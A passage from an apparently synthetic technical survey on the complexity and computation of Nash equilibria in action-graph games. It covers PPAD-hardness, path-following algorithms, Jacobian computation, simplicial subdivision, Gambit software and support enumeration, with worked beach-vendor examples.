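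*The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful result for a single type. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in 3-sparse games where every payoff is 0 or 1, with a permitted error that shrinks like a power of 1/m, where m is the number of actions. There is a polynomial-time algorithm for 2-sparse games of this kind.

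One can turn such a game into a symmetric one by letting each player choose any row or column. If one chooses a row and the other a column, they receive the original game's payoffs; otherwise both receive 0. Each action still has at most three neighbours. In an equilibrium of the symmetric game, one player's probabilities on the rows and the other's on the columns, each rescaled to sum to 1, form an equilibrium of the original game.

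This fails only if both players always choose columns or both always choose rows. Preprocessing the original game rules this out. If the row player always earns 0 in some column, then any cell there in which the column player earns 1 is a pure equilibrium, because the row player can't do better in that column and the column player already has the highest payoff. If there is no such cell, one can delete the column. The same argument applies to rows in which the column player always earns 0. Afterwards, every column contains a 1 for the row player and every row a 1 for the column player, so if both players always chose columns, each could gain by switching to a row, and vice versa.

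The argument also works for approximate equilibria, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete for action-graph games with a single type, even with two players and at most three neighbours per action.

### When the error stays fixed

All these proofs allow ε to shrink as the game grows, so they don't rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed error such as 0.01. In sparse two-player games, such an error is trivial to achieve. *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2011) credits Shang-Hua Teng with the observation that both players can choose all their actions with equal probability. In a 3-sparse game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and 300 actions per player, every action then has an expected payoff of at most 3/300, so nobody can gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

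For games with many players, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some small fixed ε, even if every player has two actions, interacts with at most three others and earns a sum of pairwise payoffs. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos showed that the exact threshold for graphical games with two actions per player is 1/2. The problem is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2, and if everybody tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. Under the stricter definition, in which every action in the support must be within ε of the best, the problem is hard for every fixed ε below 1.

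An action graph can encode a graphical game with the same players, actions and payoffs, so these thresholds also apply to action-graph games of unrestricted treewidth. At treewidth 1, the copy gadget reduces an error of ε to ε²/144 for players with three neighbours. If ε is fixed, so is ε²/144, and the problem stays PPAD-hard. An error of 0.4 becomes about 0.001. The loss is smaller under the stricter definition, because G never makes a bet that is worse by more than the permitted error. Each copy is then off by at most that error, and 0.4 becomes 0.4/7, or about 0.06. The gadget's payoffs run from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to between 0 and 1 halves both figures.

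The majority-vote construction doesn't preserve a fixed error as it stands, because it needs ε below 1/(18n). Without this condition, a player might put a tiny probability on a bad action while losing almost no payoff, and thousands of such players could change the result of a vote. The stricter definition removes this obstacle because no player puts any probability on a bad action. A losing action can then win the vote only when its pair is empty. With c = 10, this happens less than 0.2% of the time, so 30 players for each original player are enough. Finding an equilibrium under the stricter definition is therefore PPAD-hard for some fixed error even with 10 types, the number of colours that always suffices.

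Under the looser definition, the total wasted probability is small, so it can distort the votes in only a small share of the pairs. Translating back then gives strategies for the graphical game in which all but a small fraction of the players are close to a best response. Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had shown that finding even this weaker kind of equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. Deng and colleagues note that a 2026 OpenAI preprint proved the conjecture. Achieving a fixed error with 10 types is therefore PPAD-hard under the looser definition as well.

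None of this covers a single type with bounded in-degree. Without the bound on the in-degree, there is a different kind of evidence that a fixed error is hard. For a fixed number of players, a fixed ε and a full payoff table of length N, an algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N). This is much faster than exponential, so theorists don't expect the problem to be PPAD-complete. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that for some fixed ε this running time is nearly the best possible for two players, if the basic PPAD problem of following a line to its end takes close to exponential time.

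Deng and colleagues extended the bound to every fixed ε below 1, under the same assumption. Their games are symmetric, and so have a single type, with payoffs of 0 or 1 and a number of players that depends only on ε. Each player of the new game picks a sequence of action profiles of the original game and earns 1 if the sequence passes several rounds of filtering. The filtering keeps the average payoff low, but if the players failed to find an equilibrium of the original game, each would have a deviation worth nearly 1. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors when there are few players. The best reach an error of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three. A simple method gives 1 − 1/k for k players, but under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a fixed error below 1 for every number of players.

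### Anonymous games

Anonymous games with a fixed number of actions are easier to approximate than the games built from copy gadgets, even though their players may have different payoff functions, which makes each player a separate type in the action graph. For these games, Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found an algorithm that computes an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for every fixed ε, although the degree of the polynomial may grow as ε shrinks.

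Rounding works better in these games because players need not all use the same strategy. Suppose 20 vendors each choose a spot with probability 0.23, so that 4.6 are there on average. If everyone rounds to 0.25, the average rises to 5. If 12 vendors round up to 0.25 and 8 round down to 0.20, the average stays at 4.6 and the variation around it changes only slightly. The grid spacing therefore doesn't have to shrink as more players join. This averaging is impossible in the copy-gadget games, because only one player can use a given action.

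Anonymous games also become hard when the allowed error is much smaller. Xi Chen, David Durfee and Anthi Orfanou proved that finding an ε-equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete with only seven actions if ε is exponentially small in the number of players. By contrast, according to Daskalakis and colleagues, symmetric games can be solved exactly in polynomial time as long as the number of actions grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the number of players. The beach with five spots is one of these games, however many vendors there are.

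### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The PPAD-completeness proofs in this section don't rely on any assumption about running times. Lower bounds such as N^(log N) do, and for many problems researchers have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Its algorithm, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), decides whether a formula has a solution, and also counts the solutions, in 2^(n · log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by a Claude model. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

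Some results about equilibria relied directly on the hypothesis. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used it in 2015 to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest possible total payoff takes quasi-polynomial time in two-player games. Their theorem is still true, but its assumption is false. A weaker bound should still hold. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that 3-SAT may still require more than 2^(n^(1−ξ)) steps for every fixed ξ > 0, and show that most lower-bound proofs work under this weaker assumption with a small loss.

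The bounds by Rubinstein and by Deng and colleagues assume a separate hypothesis about PPAD. The new algorithms are relevant to it because the search for the end of a line can be written as a 3-SAT formula. But they reduce the exponent only by a factor smaller than a power of log n, which the hypothesis already allows, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the algorithms don't directly contradict it. The result by Lampis and Lu on pure equilibria of graphical games assumes that FPT and W[1] are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this, but its failure doesn't imply that they are equal.

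OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference to computing equilibria in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

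## Algorithms that follow a path to an equilibrium

The hardness results describe worst cases, and people still want equilibria for particular games. Most general algorithms for games with three or more players start from a point where the solution is easy to find and follow a path to an equilibrium. No polynomial bound on the length of these paths is known. But computing expected payoffs is most of the work at each step, and the player-by-player method does this quickly for action-graph games.

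### The global Newton method

Govindan and Wilson (2003), in *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria*, first add a bonus to every player's payoff for each action, whatever the other players do. If the bonuses are large enough, each player takes the action with the largest bonus, so the game has a single, obvious equilibrium. The algorithm then multiplies all the bonuses by a number λ, which starts at 1, and follows the equilibrium as λ falls. At λ = 0 the bonuses are gone, and the players' strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

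Payoffs in the beach game run from 3 to 12, so a vendor whose bonus for one spot exceeds each of their other bonuses by more than 9 will always choose that spot.

Matching Pennies is small enough to show the whole path. Suppose player 1, who wants the sides to match, gets a bonus of 4 for playing heads, and player 2 gets a bonus of 2 for playing heads.

| λ | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | What ends the stage |
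|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | tails becomes as good as heads for player 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 0 | player 2 has switched to tails |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 1 | 0 | tails becomes as good as heads for player 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 0.75 | 0 | heads becomes as good as tails for player 2 |
| 0.25 to 0 | 0.75 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | the bonuses have gone |

In two of these stages the strategies change while λ stays constant. In larger games λ can also rise again for a while before it falls to zero, so a program can't just lower λ in small steps and look for the nearest equilibrium each time.

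The algorithm follows the path with an equation that every equilibrium satisfies. Let V(σ) list the expected payoff of every action when the players use the strategies σ, and let R replace each player's list of numbers with the nearest probability distribution. Then σ is an equilibrium exactly when

σ = R(σ + V(σ)).

In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, player 1 plays each side with probability 0.5 and earns an expected 0.5 from either. Adding the probabilities to the payoffs gives (1, 1), and the nearest distribution is (0.5, 0.5), which matches player 1's strategy as required. If player 2 played heads with probability 0.7, the sum would be (1.2, 0.8) and the nearest distribution (0.7, 0.3), so player 1's strategy would have to change.

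With bonuses b, the program keeps track of w = σ + V(σ) + λb instead of σ itself. At the start of the example, player 1's part of w is (1 + 1 + 4, 0) = (6, 0), which R turns into (1, 0). As λ falls, player 1 keeps showing heads, but the gap between the two numbers shrinks. When it reaches 1, player 1 is ready to start mixing. The points on the path are the solutions of

F(w, λ) = w − R(w) − V(R(w)) − λb = 0.

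To stay on the path, the program has to change w and λ together so that F remains zero. Let J be the payoff Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each expected payoff changes with each probability, and let R′ be the matrix of derivatives of R. Define M = I − (I + J)R′, where I is the identity matrix. A step along the path then changes w in proportion to adj(M)·b and λ in proportion to det(M). The adjugate adj(M) equals det(M) times the inverse of M where that inverse exists, but it is defined even where M has no inverse. At those points det(M) is zero, so λ stops changing, as it does twice in the example.

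Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a random bonus for every action, and start at λ = 1 with everyone playing the action with their largest bonus.
2. Compute the payoff Jacobian at the current strategies, and from it the direction of the path.
3. Move in that direction, stopping exactly at any point where an action enters or leaves a player's support, because the path bends there.
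4. If λ has passed zero, record the equilibrium. Stop, or carry on and look for more.
5. Correct any error that has built up, and return to step 2.

For almost every choice of bonuses, the path has no branches or dead ends and reaches λ = 0 at least once. It can cross zero several times, and a program that follows it to the end finds an odd number of equilibria, but not necessarily all of them. Blum and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard when each player has two actions and payoffs depend on at most five players. Since an action graph can encode any graphical game, the same holds for action-graph games.

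With two players, the path consists of straight segments, so the program can jump from one bend to the next. If only one action gets a bonus, these jumps are the steps of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the standard method for two-player games. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel later constructed two-player games in which that algorithm always takes exponentially many steps, so the global Newton method can also take exponentially many.

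With more players the path curves, and a program that moves in straight steps drifts away from it. Every few steps, Blum and colleagues search for a nearby w that brings F back to zero. If that fails, they take shorter steps, and as a last resort they "wobble", changing the bonuses so that the current point lies exactly on a path. This removes the error at once, but the new path is no longer guaranteed to connect to the starting point, and the program occasionally cycles. The usual remedy is to restart with new random bonuses and shorter steps.

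### The payoff Jacobian

The payoff Jacobian has a row and a column for every action of every player. The entry in player i's row for action a and player j's column for action b is the rate at which i's expected payoff from a changes with the probability that j plays b. With four vendors and five spots, the matrix is 20 × 20.

Each entry is itself an expected payoff. Player i's expected payoff from a is an average over j's actions:

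V = Σ σⱼ(b) · (i's expected payoff from a when j plays b).

The probability σⱼ(b) appears only once in this sum, so the derivative with respect to it is its coefficient. Each entry of the Jacobian is therefore the expected payoff when two players' actions are fixed and everyone else follows their mixed strategy.

In the example from the section on expected payoffs, vendor A stands at spot 1 and earns 7.25 on average. B chooses spot 1 or 5, C chooses spot 2 or 3, and D chooses spot 1, 2 or 4. This is A's row for spot 1:

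| Other vendor | At spot 1 | At spot 2 | At spot 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.75 | 8.75 | 9.75 |
| C | 4.375 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| D | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

B goes to spot 1 half the time and to spot 5 half the time, so A's expected payoff is the average of 4.75 and 9.75, which is 7.25. If B moved a probability of 0.1 from spot 5 to spot 1, A's expected payoff would fall by 0.1 × (9.75 − 4.75) = 0.5.

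A program could compute every entry separately with the player-by-player method. Jiang and colleagues save work because many entries are equal:

- A player's payoff doesn't depend on their own probabilities once their action is fixed, so the entries for a player's own actions are zero. In the beach game this covers 100 of the 400 entries.
- Another player's actions outside the neighbourhood all have the same effect. This is why the table above has a single column for spots 3, 4 and 5. It leaves 216 different numbers to compute.
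- If two players can both choose two actions, it doesn't matter which of them is where. A's payoff at spot 1 with B at spot 2 equals B's payoff at spot 1 with A at spot 2. This halves the number again, to 108.
- If another player's strategy always has the same effect on the payoff, the entry for that effect is simply the ordinary expected payoff. If B always chose spot 5, A's entry for B at spot 5 would be A's expected payoff at spot 1.

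### Taking one player out

Computing the remaining entries still involves mostly the same work. For A's row, the program needs the distribution of configurations without B, then without C, then without D. With 20 vendors, it would need 19 such distributions, each built by adding 18 vendors to the graph one at a time. Jiang and colleagues instead compute the distribution with all 19 other vendors once, then get each of these distributions by removing one vendor from it.

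Removing a player is polynomial division. If x stands for a vendor joining A at spot 1 and y for a vendor at spot 2, the strategies of B, C and D are (x + 1)/2, (y + 1)/2 and (x + y + 2)/4. Their product is

(2 + 3x + 3y + 4xy + x² + y² + x²y + xy²)/16,

and dividing it by (x + y + 2)/4 gives the distribution without D. The program can work up from the constant term:

- The constant 2/16 is the probability that B, C and D are all elsewhere. D is elsewhere with probability 1/2, so B and C are both elsewhere with probability 2/16 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4.
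- The coefficient of x, 3/16, covers two cases: one of B and C is at spot 1 and D is elsewhere, or D is at spot 1 and the others are elsewhere. The second has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. That leaves 2/16, and dividing by 1/2 gives 1/4.
- The coefficients of y and xy also come out at 1/4.

The product of B's and C's polynomials is (1 + x + y + xy)/4. The program uses this product to get all of A's entries for D by placing D at each spot in turn.

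This works because counts are additive. It fails for a function node that takes the highest bid in an auction. If one bidder always bids the maximum allowed, the highest bid is always that amount, so its distribution doesn't depend on what the other bidders did.

In 2004 Bhat and Leyton-Brown recognised that the Jacobian's entries for distant actions were equal. But they could bound the time to compute the Jacobian by a polynomial only in symmetric games with a bounded in-degree, and only when all players use the same strategy. Otherwise their running time was exponential in the number of players. The player-by-player method of 2006 removed that restriction.

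### Symmetric games

If a game is symmetric, the algorithm can look for an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. It gives all players the same bonuses, so they all start on the same action. Nothing later distinguishes them, so they share a strategy along the whole path. On the beach, suppose the only bonus is for spot 1. All four vendors start there and earn 3 plus the bonus. They stay until the bonus drops to 9, when an empty spot further east would earn a vendor just as much.

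The Jacobian then has only one row and one column per action. Its entry for actions a and b is n − 1 times the expected payoff of a player at a when one other player is at b and the rest play the common strategy. The factor n − 1 appears because changing the common strategy changes the behaviour of all n − 1 opponents.

In the beach game, the matrix shrinks from 20 × 20 to 5 × 5, with at most 18 different entries. If every vendor chooses each spot with equal probability, a vendor at spot 1 expects a payoff of 4.84 when one other vendor is known to be there too, 8.36 when one is known to be at spot 2, and 9.36 when one is known to be further away. The entries in the row for spot 1 are three times these numbers.

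The matrix stays 5 × 5 for any number of vendors. With several types of player, it has one row for each action of each type, so the ice cream vendor game with ten vendors of each type needs a 12 × 12 matrix instead of a 120 × 120 one. The smaller matrix also speeds up the matrix calculations in each step, because the time they take grows at least with the cube of the number of rows.

### Iterated polymatrix approximation

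In 2004 Govindan and Wilson proposed a faster method that uses the same matrix. In a polymatrix game, where each player's payoff is a sum of two-player games, the Jacobian is the same whatever the players' strategies. An extension of the Lemke–Howson algorithm can solve such games quickly, so the method replaces the game with a polymatrix game that resembles it near the current strategies:

1. Start with randomly chosen strategies σ.
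2. Compute the payoff Jacobian at σ, and use its entries as the payoffs of a polymatrix game.
3. Solve the polymatrix game.
4. Move σ towards the solution, using the results of the last two rounds to estimate how far to go.
5. Stop when σ and the solution are close enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the beach example, A's payoff at spot 1 in the polymatrix game is the sum of one number from each row of the table of entries, divided by 3. Each row averages 7.25 under the vendors' strategies, so A's expected payoff is 7.25 in both games. The two games' expected payoffs also match for every other vendor and spot, so σ is an equilibrium of the polymatrix game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the original.

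The two games differ away from σ. If B and D both stand at spot 1 and C is at spot 2, A's payoff is (4.75 + 6.75 + 4.5)/3, or about 5.33, in the polymatrix game, but the true payoff is 12/3 − 1 = 3. The solution of one round can therefore be a poor starting point for the next. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and it gets stuck in some games.

The polymatrix method is often much faster than the global Newton method, and the two work well together. Blum and colleagues run the polymatrix method first, then calculate the bonuses that would make its approximate answer an exact equilibrium. If the answer is good, these bonuses are small, so the global Newton method starts from a game close to the original. The path from there is not guaranteed to reach λ = 0, but in their experience it always did once they required a sufficiently accurate answer from the polymatrix method.

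### Simplicial subdivision

Simplicial subdivision needs only expected payoffs, not derivatives. Van der Laan, Talman and van der Heyden published it in 1987, building on Herbert Scarf's 1967 method for finding fixed points. The algorithm lays a grid over the space of mixed strategies, labels the grid points, and moves from cell to cell until it finds one with every label.

A shorter beach with three spots shows the idea. If all four vendors use the same strategy, the possible strategies form a triangle whose corners stand for always choosing spot 1, 2 or 3. A grid with steps of 1/4 contains 15 strategies and divides the triangle into 16 small ones. Label each strategy with the spot that has the lowest expected payoff among the spots it uses, and break ties in favour of the lower number:

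```
        2
       2 2
      1 2 2
     1 1 3 3
    1 1 1 3 3
```

The top corner stands for always choosing spot 2, the bottom left for spot 1 and the bottom right for spot 3. One small triangle near the middle has all three labels, meaning that spot 1 is the worst at one of its corners, spot 2 at another and spot 3 at the third. These corners are close together and payoffs change continuously, so all three spots must have similar payoffs there.

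To find this triangle without labelling the whole grid, the program starts on the left side of the large triangle, at the edge between a 1 and a 2. It enters the small triangle behind that edge. If the third corner has label 3, the search ends. If not, the triangle has exactly one other edge between a 1 and a 2, and the program leaves through it. Here the walk passes through two small triangles and ends in the third.

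No triangle has more than two edges between a 1 and a 2, so the walk can't return to a triangle it has visited. It could leave the grid only on the left side, because the other two sides have no such edges. The left side has an odd number of them, so walks that enter and leave there can't pair them all, and at least one leads to a triangle with all three labels. PPAD is based on the same structure, in which a line with one end must have another.

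The centre of the triangle with all three labels gives each spot probability 1/3. The payoffs at the three spots are then 6.22, 5.22 and 6.22, so a vendor can gain 0.33 by avoiding spot 2. The true equilibrium has probabilities of about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. To get closer, the program starts again from the approximate answer with a finer grid. By default, Gambit starts with every player choosing all their actions with equal probability, halves the grid step each time, and stops when no player can gain more than a small amount.

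The full algorithm gives each player a separate strategy, so the space has many more dimensions. Four vendors choosing among three spots give eight dimensions, and each cell has nine corners. Twenty vendors and five spots give 80 dimensions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Restarting near the last answer usually keeps the walks short, but there is no useful bound on their length.

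### Four programs on one small game

Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, ran Gambit's programs on a game with three players and two actions each. The game has nine equilibria, the most isolated equilibria possible at this size.

| Method | Equilibria found |
|---|---|
| Global Newton | 7 |
| Iterated polymatrix approximation | 1 |
| Simplicial subdivision, from six starting points | 1, the same as the polymatrix method |
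| Quantal response tracing | 1 |

The global Newton method found seven equilibria in a single run, because its path crossed λ = 0 seven times. After the first crossing, λ moved back and forth between 0.56 and −1.97. The method missed two equilibria. The polymatrix method and simplicial subdivision both found one of them, and quantal response tracing found the other, so the four programs together found all nine.

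Quantal response tracing also follows a path, but it perturbs the players' accuracy instead of their payoffs. Each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows they respond more precisely to the others' choices. Turocy considered it the most reliable way to find one equilibrium in games with three or more players, partly, he said, because he had spent so much time on the implementation.

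He then tried a game whose equilibria include a continuous curve. The guarantee excludes special cases like this one. The global Newton method stopped at λ = 0.000025, almost at the end, because its error was too large. The polymatrix method wrongly reported an equilibrium in which everyone plays their first action. Players 1 and 2 each earn 0 there, and either could earn 3 by switching. An answer from any method is worth checking.

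### Measured running times

Jiang and colleagues tested the Jacobian computation and two of the algorithms on the cluster of 3.2 GHz Xeon machines they had used for expected payoffs. They took the global Newton method from GameTracer and simplicial subdivision from Gambit, and replaced only the code that computes payoffs and Jacobians. The original and modified versions of each algorithm follow the same path and return the same equilibrium, so any difference in speed comes from the representation.

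They tested the Jacobian on coffee shop games with 3 to 10 players on a five-by-five grid, and with 4 players on grids of various lengths. For each game they drew 100 random sets of strategies with partial support. Sharing work between entries made the calculation about 50 times as fast as computing each entry separately with the player-by-player method. Both programs used the action-graph representation, so this speedup is in addition to the savings over the normal form. On the five-by-five grid, a shop's row has 26 columns for each opponent but only four different values, because an opponent can be on the same block, next to it, elsewhere or out of the market. The rest of the speedup must come from swapping players and reusing distributions.

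The running time of the global Newton method varies greatly with the bonuses. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran each game with ten sets of random bonuses and compared the two versions separately for each set. They stopped each run at the first equilibrium, with a limit of one day. They tested simplicial subdivision on ten random games of each size, always starting with every player choosing all actions with equal probability.

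| Algorithm and game | Normal form | Action graph |
|---|---|---|
| Global Newton, coffee shop on a 4 × 4 grid | out of memory beyond 5 players | 12 players within a day for most bonuses |
| Global Newton, coffee shop with 4 players | slower at every size, by a growing factor | 49 actions within an hour |
| Global Newton, job market with 13 actions | out of memory beyond 6 players | 16 players in 24 minutes on average |
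| Simplicial subdivision, random graphs with 5 actions | out of memory beyond 5 players | most games with 8 players within a day |
| Simplicial subdivision, random graphs with 4 players and 16 actions | about 2 hours | about 3 minutes |

The coffee shop game with 12 players would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ payoffs in normal form, while the action graph stores 5,824. In the job market game with six players, the largest the normal-form program could handle, the action-graph program was about 100 times as fast. For simplicial subdivision on the four-by-four coffee shop grid, it was about 3 times as fast with three players and 30 times as fast with four.

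A compact representation also can't shorten the long walks through the grid that simplicial subdivision sometimes takes. Because of these walks, some games with eight players and five actions each took more than a day, even though their normal form has only about 3 million payoffs, which any computer can store. The normal-form program's memory trouble with six players must have come from its implementation, because the payoff table for such a game has only 93,750 numbers.

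### The job market with twenty players

The largest game that Jiang and colleagues solved was the job market, where people choose a field and a level of education, with 20 players. Each player earns

R / (c + 0.1·d) − K,

where c is the number of people with the same field and level, and d is the number on neighbouring actions. The reward R is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 for the five levels from high school to a PhD, and the cost K is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A PhD is worth 5 to someone who has no competition and nothing to someone who shares the field with one other PhD. At every level the payoff reaches zero when c + 0.1·d is 2, so a crowded market can make any choice a losing one.

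The global Newton method found an equilibrium in 860 seconds. This was a single run, which is why it could be shorter than the average for 16 players. Some players randomise in this equilibrium, so the expected number of people choosing some options isn't a whole number. In normal form, the game would have 20 × 13²⁰ payoffs, or about 3.8 × 10²³, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ gigabytes at eight bytes each. Jiang and colleagues give this number of payoffs as 9.4 × 10¹³⁴, which is far too large.

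Running time depends on the payoffs as much as on the size of the game. A coffee shop game with 16 players on a four-by-four grid took 77 seconds and gave a pure equilibrium when each player's payoff was 20, minus the square of the number of shops on the same block, minus the number on surrounding blocks, minus the logarithm of one plus the number elsewhere. With random payoffs, a game with 12 players could take most of a day. An ice cream vendor game with 16 vendors took 9 seconds and also gave a pure equilibrium. More vendors chose the ends of the beach than the middle, because the ends have fewer neighbours.

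### Current software

Bhat, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and David Thompson added action-graph games to Gambit in version 14. As of June 2026, Gambit's *Detailed table of contents* lists file formats for action-graph games and for their extension to players with private information. It also lists ten programs for computing equilibria, including `gambit-gnm` for the global Newton method, `gambit-ipa` for the polymatrix method, `gambit-simpdiv` for simplicial subdivision and `gambit-logit` for quantal response tracing.

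Jiang in 2016 named the global Newton method, simplicial subdivision and quantal response tracing among the solvers that benefit from computing expected payoffs quickly. The polymatrix method can also benefit, because it needs only the Jacobian from the game. Three other programs, `gambit-lp`, `gambit-lcp` and `gambit-enummixed`, solve only two-player games, where an action graph helps little because the payoff table is already small.

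The global Newton program is still a wrapper around GameTracer 0.2, which Blum and Shelton wrote in 2002, so the limits in the 2011 experiments probably reflect the algorithm and its code as well as the machines of the time. Newer hardware is better suited to other methods, because each step along a path depends on the one before. Replicator dynamics is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it can run from many starting points at once on a graphics card, as in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's software.

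## Support enumeration

Support enumeration resembles how people solve small games by hand. The program picks a set of actions for each player to use with positive probability, then looks for probabilities on those actions that form an equilibrium. If there are none, it tries another combination of sets. There are finitely many combinations, so the search always ends.

### Testing a guess

Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, made this old idea fast by choosing a good order for the guesses and discarding hopeless ones early. To test a guess, their program looks for probabilities and a number vᵢ for each player i that satisfy three conditions:

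- every action in player i's guessed support has an expected payoff of exactly vᵢ;
- every other action of player i has an expected payoff of at most vᵢ;
- player i's probabilities are non-negative, sum to 1 and are zero outside the support.

Any solution to these conditions is a Nash equilibrium. With two players, the conditions are linear and easy to solve. With three or more, the expected payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities, so the conditions form a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

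In the beach example, suppose vendor A uses spot 1, B mixes between spots 2 and 3, C uses spot 4 and D uses spot 5. Let p be the probability that B chooses spot 3. B earns 11 at either spot, A earns 11 + p, C earns 11 − p and D earns 11, and none of them can do better elsewhere. These supports therefore give an equilibrium for every p between 0 and 1, and the equilibria form a line segment joining two of the pure equilibria.

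### The order of the guesses

In games with three or more players, the program first tries the guesses with the fewest total actions, because there are fewer of them, their equations are shorter, and many games have an equilibrium with small supports. Among guesses of the same size, it starts with those in which the players' supports are about equally large. The beach game has 31⁴ = 923,521 possible guesses, and the program begins with the 625 that give each vendor a single spot.

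The program fixes one player's support at a time and checks for conditionally dominated actions after each choice. An action is conditionally dominated if another action of the same player gives a strictly higher payoff against every combination of actions still available to the others. For example, if A, B and C are all at spot 1, A gets at most 4 there but would get at least 6 at spot 3, wherever D goes. The program therefore abandons this branch without trying D's five spots. This never discards an equilibrium, because no player uses a dominated action in equilibrium.

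If a guess gives every player a single action and passes this check, it is a pure equilibrium, and there are no equations to solve. If the program tries the spots from west to east, the first equilibrium it finds has the vendors at spots 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Support enumeration finds equilibria with small supports first, and these are often easier to justify as predictions. In the tests by Porter and colleagues, the largest equilibria found by the global Newton method used about four of each player's five actions, although the same games had equilibria with at most two actions per player. If the program keeps running, it can find every equilibrium, or establish that no pure equilibrium exists. But it is slow to reach equilibria with large supports. On the beach, the equilibrium in which all four vendors use the same probabilities covers all five spots, so it comes last, after 923,520 other guesses.

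Porter and colleagues compared their support enumeration program with simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method on games with six players and five actions each. The games came from 22 families in GAMUT, a program that generates test games of kinds found in the research literature. Support enumeration had the lowest median time in every family. In games with six players, seven or eight actions each and random payoffs, it solved most, while the other two methods solved none within half an hour.

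Much of this success came from the test games, because most of the families usually had a pure equilibrium. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, examined five GAMUT families and found that only random graphical games regularly lacked an easy equilibrium. Porter and colleagues had the most difficulty with games in which one player's gain tended to be another's loss, because these have fewer equilibria and their supports tend to be larger.

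### Three changes for action graphs

The original support-enumeration program can read its payoffs from an action graph, but some of its steps then take time exponential in the length ℓ of the game's description. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games via Support Enumeration* (Thompson, Leung and Leyton-Brown, 2011) replaces three parts of the program.

The first is the dominance test. To find out whether spot 2 dominates spot 1 for one of 20 vendors, the original program may have to try all 5¹⁹ combinations of the others' spots. But the two payoffs depend only on how many vendors are at spots 1, 2 and 3, and the other 19 vendors can produce just 1,540 combinations of these counts.

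Thompson and colleagues first computed all such configurations with the player-by-player method used for expected payoffs, then compared the payoffs. This takes polynomial time, but it was often slower than brute force, which can stop as soon as it finds one case where the supposedly dominated action does at least as well. Their final version is a depth-first search that fixes the other players' actions one at a time and backtracks whenever it reaches a configuration it has already seen with the same number of players fixed. In the 20-vendor example, it visits at most 8,855 partial configurations and usually stops much sooner.

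If ζ is the largest number of configurations over any one neighbourhood, the two neighbourhoods together have at most ζ² configurations. The search has one level for each of the n players and can extend each configuration in at most m ways, where m is the largest number of actions any player has. Looking up a configuration takes time proportional to the largest in-degree. Both ζ and the in-degree are at most proportional to ℓ, so the test takes O(nmℓ³) time.

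The second change is to the equations. If the system is written directly, the expected payoff of an end spot on the beach is a sum of up to 5³ = 125 products with four vendors, and up to 5¹⁹ with 20. Thompson and colleagues instead write out the steps of the player-by-player method, as in the reduction to two-player games, and turn each step into an equation. With A at spot 1, b₁, b₂ and b₀ are again the probabilities that B is at spot 1, at spot 2 or elsewhere, and likewise for C and D. After C arrives, q21 is the probability that two vendors (counting A) are at spot 1 and one is at spot 2.

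```
after B:   p10 = b0      p20 = b1      p11 = b2

after C:   q10 = p10*c0
           q20 = p20*c0 + p10*c1
           q11 = p11*c0 + p10*c2
           q30 = p20*c1
           q21 = p20*c2 + p11*c1
           q12 = p11*c2

after D:   r10 = q10*d0
           r20 = q20*d0 + q10*d1
           ... and eight more

payoff:    V = 12*r10 + 11*r11 + 10*r12 + 9*r13 + 6*r20
               + 5*r21 + 4*r22 + 4*r30 + 3*r31 + 3*r40
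```

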